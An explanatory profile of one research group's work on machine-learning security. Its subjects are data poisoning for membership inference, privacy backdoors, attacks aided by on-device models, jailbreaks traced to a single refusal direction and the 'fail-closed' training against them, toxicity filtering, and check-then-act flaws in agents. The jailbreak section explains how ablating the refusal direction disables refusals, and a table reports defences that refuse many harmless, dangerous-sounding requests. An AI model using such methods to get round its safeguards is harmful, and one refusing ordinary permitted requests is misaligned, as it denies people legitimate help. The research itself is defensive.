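A similar attack works on neural networks, although they don't classify by counting votes in this way. The attacker adds several copies of the target to the training data, all with the same wrong label, which makes the correctly labelled original an outlier. In one example, the model's confidence that a picture of a ship showed a ship was between 99.98% and 100% whether or not it had trained on the picture. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was in the training data and at most 2.4% if it was not. Correctly labelled copies would not have helped, because the model would then have been confident in both cases.

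The main test targeted 250 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, with each model trained on about 25,000 images. The attacker could mistake only one in every 1,000 images outside the training data for a training image. Under that limit, the attack identified 7% of the targets in the training data without poisoning, and 59% with eight poisoned copies of each target. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the share rose from 22% to 69%. Typical images lost the most privacy. Among the 5% hardest to identify, four copies raised the share from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning can also remove the need for shadow models, because with 16 copies a single confidence threshold for all images worked nearly as well.

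Tramèr and colleagues also tried the attack on small versions of GPT-2, which they trained on Wikipedia articles containing secret six-digit numbers. An attacker who could choose the words before a secret and add 64 poisoned passages needed a median of 230 guesses to find it, compared with 9,018 without poisoning.

Another test covered organisations, such as two hospitals, that train a model together. Cryptographic protocols let them do this without showing each other their records, but do not limit what the finished model reveals. A dishonest partner who supplied half the data, all with the same label, could identify half of the other side's records while wrongly naming 3% of records that were not used in training. Without the poisoned data, identifying as many meant wrongly naming 24%. The cryptography does not prevent this attack because the dishonest partner follows the protocol exactly.

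The group also tested a defense that is similar to gradient clipping but needs less computation: it caps the error on each example. With a moderate cap, one poisoned copy still helped the attacker a little, but further copies made the attack less effective. Ordinary membership inference still worked almost as well as before, and the cap had no effect on the dishonest partner. A much stricter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the attack's remaining success.

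Differential privacy should stop the attack because it limits how much any one record can affect the model, even in poisoned data. Tramèr and colleagues argued this but didn't test it. DP-SGD was designed to provide differential privacy, but using it to stop the attack could greatly reduce accuracy. In the 2020 experiments, it already reduced accuracy at settings too weak to give meaningful privacy.

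Mislabelling seems to matter more for membership inference than poisoning in general. *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) found that planting a backdoor had less effect than poisoning with mislabelled data.

*Truth Serum* requires the attacker to get obviously mislabelled copies into someone else's private training data, where a careful curator might spot them. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. The attacker tampers with a pre-trained model and posts it online, and the victim downloads it and trains it further on clean private data. With a small language model and a set of personal details, the share of records identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 5% to 87%. Each record appeared ten times in the training data, which makes memorising easier. With a popular low-memory training method, the share was at most 6.5%.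 The paper recommends that developers publish checksums, short fingerprints of their files that would expose an altered copy.

### What a phone reveals about a server

The published model in *Privacy Backdoors* harms the person who downloads it, but publishing a model can also harm the publisher. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) consider a company that screens uploaded photographs with a large model on its server and puts a compressed version on phones. An attacker wants an adversarial example that the server's filter will let through.

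The quickest way to make an adversarial example is to calculate how each pixel affects the model's error, which requires the model's weights. Without them, the attacker has to estimate those effects by sending the server one altered picture after another, often thousands of times, and the company may notice and block the account. But adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one model also fools a similar one, so the attacker can extract the phone's model, work out the changes on it in private, and use the server only to correct them.

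The paper tested 19 pairs of server and on-device models, built with six compression methods. These are the results for a ResNet50 server model on CIFAR-10, where the attacker gave up on an image after 4,000 queries:

| What the attacker has | Average queries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No other model | 3,047 | 28% |
| Own ResNet50, trained from scratch | 864 | 82% |
| Quantized on-device model | 14 | 100% |
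| Pruned on-device model | 15 | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 on-device model | 656 | 87% |
| SqueezeNet on-device model | 1,508 | 67% |

Pruning deletes about half of the weights. MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet are small designs that the company trains separately.

The quantized model cut the number of queries by a factor of about 200. The second row is arguably the fairer comparison, since an attacker with suitable data could train a substitute anyway. The factor there is about 60. SqueezeNet was less useful to the attacker than a substitute they trained themselves. The danger seems to come mainly from quick compression, which leaves the phone's model almost the same as the server's. Training a separate small model is safer, but it takes more work and the model may be less accurate.

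Tests on commercial services had mixed results. Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced on-device models that worked identically to the server versions, so the attack succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. With Google's AutoML, the on-device model did not help the query attack, which succeeded 20% of the time with it and 23% without it. Google's server returned only the predicted class and accepted only whole-number pixel values, and rounding can erase the attacker's small changes. The researchers also had to approximate the model because of the phone's file format.

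Their defence, similarity-unpairing, briefly retrains the on-device model $f_o$ so that it stays accurate but responds to small changes differently from the server model $f_s$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(f_o(x), y) + \lambda \cos\left(\nabla_x L(f_o(x), y),\; \nabla_x L(f_s(x), y)\right)$$

The symbol $\nabla_x$ stands for the gradient with respect to the input, a list of how each pixel affects the error. The cosine is 1 when the two models' gradients point in the same direction, so the second term penalises agreement between them, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The server model does not change.

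On CIFAR-10, this raised the number of queries the attack needed with a quantized model from 14 to 1,132 and lowered its success rate to 74%, while the model's accuracy was still 91%. Those results are close to what attackers could achieve with a substitute they built themselves. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the number of queries rose only from 13 to 240, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, and accuracy fell from 76% to 73%. With SqueezeNet, the defence slightly helped the attacker, whose success rate rose from 67% to 73%. The defence is useful for models made by compression that takes little computation, at least on small images, but there is little reason to apply it to the others.

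Hong and colleagues accept that the company's server model may remain open to attack, as nearly all models are. They ask only that releasing the phone version not make matters worse. The project Google began funding in 2023 has the same standard. Hong told Oregon State University that his research would contribute to "publishing models that do not increase security and privacy threats". He also pointed to growing demand for chips that run models on devices, which makes the problem more pressing.

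The project's aims go beyond the 2022 paper, which measured only adversarial examples and left privacy for later. The Google award also helped pay for *Privacy Backdoors* and the denoising defence, though neither is about phones. The 2022 paper leaves open whether companies' regular model updates could undermine similarity-unpairing. An attacker who collects several slightly different versions of a model might learn more from them together than from any one, perhaps enough to defeat the defence.

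## Language-model safety research at Oregon State

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests. The same weights produce a chatbot's refusals and its other answers, and the right prompt, known as a jailbreak, can get past the refusals. In Hong's main paper on jailbreaks, he and his student Zachary Coalson looked for the part of a model that fails when a jailbreak works, then trained models to have several such parts as backups.

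### Refusal as a single point of failure

Engineers say that a system fails open if a fault leaves it permissive, as when an electric lock releases during a power cut, and fails closed if a fault leaves it locked. In the November 2026 version of *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong argue that language models' refusals fail open, because suppressing a single feature is enough to make a model comply.

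That feature is a direction. While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find the direction, researchers average the activations over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $r$, is a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding it to the activations makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Removing it means subtracting the part of an activation $h$ that lies along $r$, which mathematicians call projection:

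$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. If the harmful average is (7, 1) and the harmless average is (4, −3), then $r$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful prompt with activation (7, 1) has 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 units along that direction. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), leaves the harmless average, (4, −3), so the activation that reaches the later layers no longer indicates that the request was harmful.

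Coalson and Hong tried this on four ordinary chat models that normally answered at most 2.5% of harmful requests. After they removed one direction, the models answered between 44% and 93% of them.

An attacker who can only type prompts cannot directly subtract the refusal direction from a model's activations. Coalson and Hong propose that jailbreaks weaken this direction through the prompt. Their best evidence is a small experiment on Google's Gemma2-9B after extra refusal training. One attack, FlipAttack, succeeded 82% of the time and reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96%. When the researchers restored the direction while the model was writing its answer, the attack never succeeded. When they instead added a random direction of the same strength, the attack still succeeded 80% of the time.

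### Training a model to refuse in several ways

To address this, Coalson and Hong remove the direction during training so that the model has to develop another. In each round, they find the model's current refusal direction, remove it along with those from all earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. In the two-number example, removing a second direction would leave nothing, but a real model has room for many. After ten rounds, they keep the version that best resists attacks on 50 separate prompts. The finished model runs with nothing removed. Like Hong's earlier training for tolerance of corrupted weights, the approach prepares a network for damage before it happens.

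Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{refuse}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{utility}}$$

$$L_{\text{refuse}} = -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful prompt})$$

$$L_{\text{utility}} = D(p_\theta,\, p_{\text{original}}) \text{ on harmless prompts}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. The first term is calculated with the known directions removed, and it is small when the model is likely to refuse a harmful prompt. In the second term, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model.

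Without the second term, training tends to produce a model that refuses nearly everything. The two-billion-parameter Gemma2-2B answered 41% of harmless requests with $\lambda = 0$ and 94.5% with $\lambda = 2$, while the attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong chose $\lambda = 1$.

They also used a gradient-based search to find their directions, instead of taking the difference of averages. The simpler method protected Gemma2-2B from attacks about as well but lowered the model's accuracy on general tests by 5.1%.

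### Results against six attacks

The main test covered five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, HumanJailbreaks, PAP and FlipAttack. Coalson and Hong ran the first three afresh against every defended model. This matters because a defence can look strong against attacks designed for a different model. An automated judge classified answers as harmful or not.

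They compared their method with four other defences that also use further training. The table gives averages over the five models. Compliance is the share of harmless requests that a model answers. The last column covers requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Compliance, ordinary requests | Compliance, dangerous-sounding requests |
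|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1% | 96.8% | 58.8% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 94.7% | 46.4% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 94.2% | 59.6% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 94.0% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 97.5% | 79.6% |

Compliance averaged 88.5% across both kinds of harmless request with fail-closed training, and between 70.5% and 77.8% with the other defences. Most of that difference comes from the dangerous-sounding requests. There were only 50 of these, and although they were different from the training prompts, they came from the same collection as some of them.

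Fail-closed training's lead over LAT in resisting attacks was 0.44 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.051), and LAT did better on the two largest models. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time with LAT and 1.1% with fail-closed training. Coalson and Hong's method also refuses fewer harmless requests than LAT, which is a better reason to prefer it.

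On Gemma2-9B, FlipAttack still succeeded 21.5% of the time, although no other attack exceeded 3%. The defence was also less effective under prefilling, a test condition that gives the attacker more control than a chat user has. Average attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but it remained between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama3-8B, the model with the best results in the main test.

To check whether the refusals had backups, Coalson and Hong removed the directions from the finished Llama3-8B one after another. Removing all ten raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a variant in which each round removed only the newest direction. It learned several directions that could cause refusal, but they depended on one another, and removing all ten raised attack success to 97%. The robustness therefore seems to come from removing every known direction in each round.

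The role of the later rounds is less clear. Directions one to five activate two to three times as strongly on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, while directions six to ten barely activate. The model still refuses without the first five, so something else must be producing the refusals. Coalson and Hong suspect a nonlinear mechanism that a search for directions cannot detect.

The jailbreaks weakened the first five directions without eliminating them. GCG reduced each by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR reduced the first two by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%.

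Removing a single direction can still disable some of the finished model's refusals, though far fewer than before. In a separate test on Llama3-8B, removing one direction found by the gradient-based method let 17% of harmful requests through, compared with 93% for the undefended model.

All five models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and none works through a problem in writing before answering, as reasoning models do. Coalson and Hong acknowledge that reasoning models may refuse by a different mechanism, so the method might not work on them directly.

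### Tracing toxic output to training data

Fail-closed training starts with a model that has already learned to produce harmful text. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop models from learning toxic language, such as insults and threats. Hong and Nicholas Carlini, by then at Anthropic, were among the co-authors.

Their method uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a piece of training data counted for slightly more. It gives a score to every token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text:

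$$S_j = -\left(g_{\text{toxic}} - g_{\text{safe}}\right)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_j)$$

The part $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x_j)$ estimates how the weights would move if token $x_j$ counted for more, where $H$ is an approximation of the Hessian. The part in brackets is the direction of weight change that would make toxic text more likely relative to harmless text. A high score means the two point in similar directions.

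The standard version scores whole documents and omits $g_{\text{safe}}$. It works badly, partly because common words such as "the" receive high scores. When the group deleted the highest-scoring half of the training data, toxicity fell by only a third and the model became noticeably worse at predicting text.

IF-Guide instead picks out the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training text. It keeps these tokens in the data and reverses their effect. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens, training minimises:

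$$L = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_\theta(x_j) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_\theta(x_j)$$

The first sum is ordinary training, which raises the probability of each token that actually comes next. The second has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probability of the toxic tokens.

The group tested a one-billion-parameter Pythia model by generating 25 continuations of each prompt. Without a defence, 59% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 6.5% after IF-Guide. Filtering out toxic documents reduced the share only to 36%, and DPO, a common method that trains on human preferences, reduced it only to 43%. The next-best result after IF-Guide was 14%, from RAD, which needs a second model to steer the text during generation.

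These figures probably overstate IF-Guide's effectiveness somewhat, because the same toxicity classifier selected the examples that guided the method and scored the results. With a classifier designed for subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, the share fell from 56% to 23%, which was still the best result of any defence in the comparison.

The method also made the models less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 18.7 to 22.2 for the Pythia model and from 17.8 to 23.0 for a Llama model of similar size. Coalson and colleagues attribute the increase to their small training set of one billion tokens. When they applied IF-Guide to models that had already been trained normally, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and the share of prompts with toxic continuations still fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3. This is convenient for developers but weakens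 the argument for intervening from the start of training.

Scoring the data takes a lot of computing time, but a small model can do it for a larger one. Scoring the training set with a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 145 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Using a 160-million-parameter model and some other time-saving changes cut this to 7.5 hours, and the selected tokens worked about as well.

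Coalson and colleagues conclude that their models lack the internal representations of toxicity that other models have. The probability of toxic words did stay below 0.4% in every layer. But in another experiment, subtracting a multiple of one direction from the final layer's activations made the model produce toxic text for every prompt. In the later paper's terms, this looks like a safeguard that fails open.

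### Agents that act on outdated information

An agent can do damage without writing an objectionable word. Suppose it reads a configuration file, finds it harmless and then installs it. If an attacker swaps the file between those two steps, the agent installs something it never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability, and it has troubled ordinary software for decades. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper by Derek Lilienthal and Hong, examines it in language-model agents. (The paper on GGUF quantization has the same main title but is unrelated.)

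Agents are prone to the problem because they stop to process one tool's result before they use the next tool. Lilienthal and Hong took 66 tasks from an existing collection, in areas such as banking, travel and office work, that required at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks could go wrong if something changed between the calls. They then tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

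- **Prompt rewriting** rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **State monitoring** watches for risky pairs of tool calls, then stops the agent and alerts the user. It caught 25% of vulnerable cases in the collection's model solutions, but only 14% in the plans that the agent itself produced.
- **Tool fusing** combines two risky calls into one operation. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

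With all three together, the share of completed tasks containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the time gap shrank by 95%. The 12% is puzzling because it is only about eight of 66 tasks, while the researchers had found 55 vulnerable plans by hand. At its 14% detection rate, the monitor would catch about eight of those 55. The drop to 8% may therefore reflect only the vulnerabilities that the monitor can detect, and most of the others may remain.

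Tool fusing looks the most promising, although it can help only where someone has identified the risky pair. A 0.07-second gap leaves little time for an attack that depends on luck, but an automated attacker who can try repeatedly might still succeed. The study measured plans and gaps but did not stage any attacks.

The problem also occurs outside test collections. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, calls Lilienthal and Hong's paper the first dedicated study of the problem in language-model agents. It also describes later work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent has planned its next click.

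### Present focus and public statements

Two other papers from February 2026 are part of Hong's turn towards language models. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* uses directions in a model's activations to study leaks of personal data, and *Asking Forever* uses such directions to study needlessly prolonged conversations.

He has also kept his older interests. His university profile still lists efficient and privacy-preserving machine learning alongside trustworthy AI, and the csauthors list includes an April 2026 paper on poisoning the rewards that a system learns from. He says he aims to build trustworthy and socially responsible systems that people can use to improve their lives and society.

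Hong has made no known public statement of his own on AI policy or large-scale AI risk. The closest is a passage on disclosure in the fail-closed paper, where Coalson and Hong accept that explaining how safeguards fail can make them easier to bypass, but argue that researchers need this openness to build safe systems. To limit the risk, they released no new jailbreaks.
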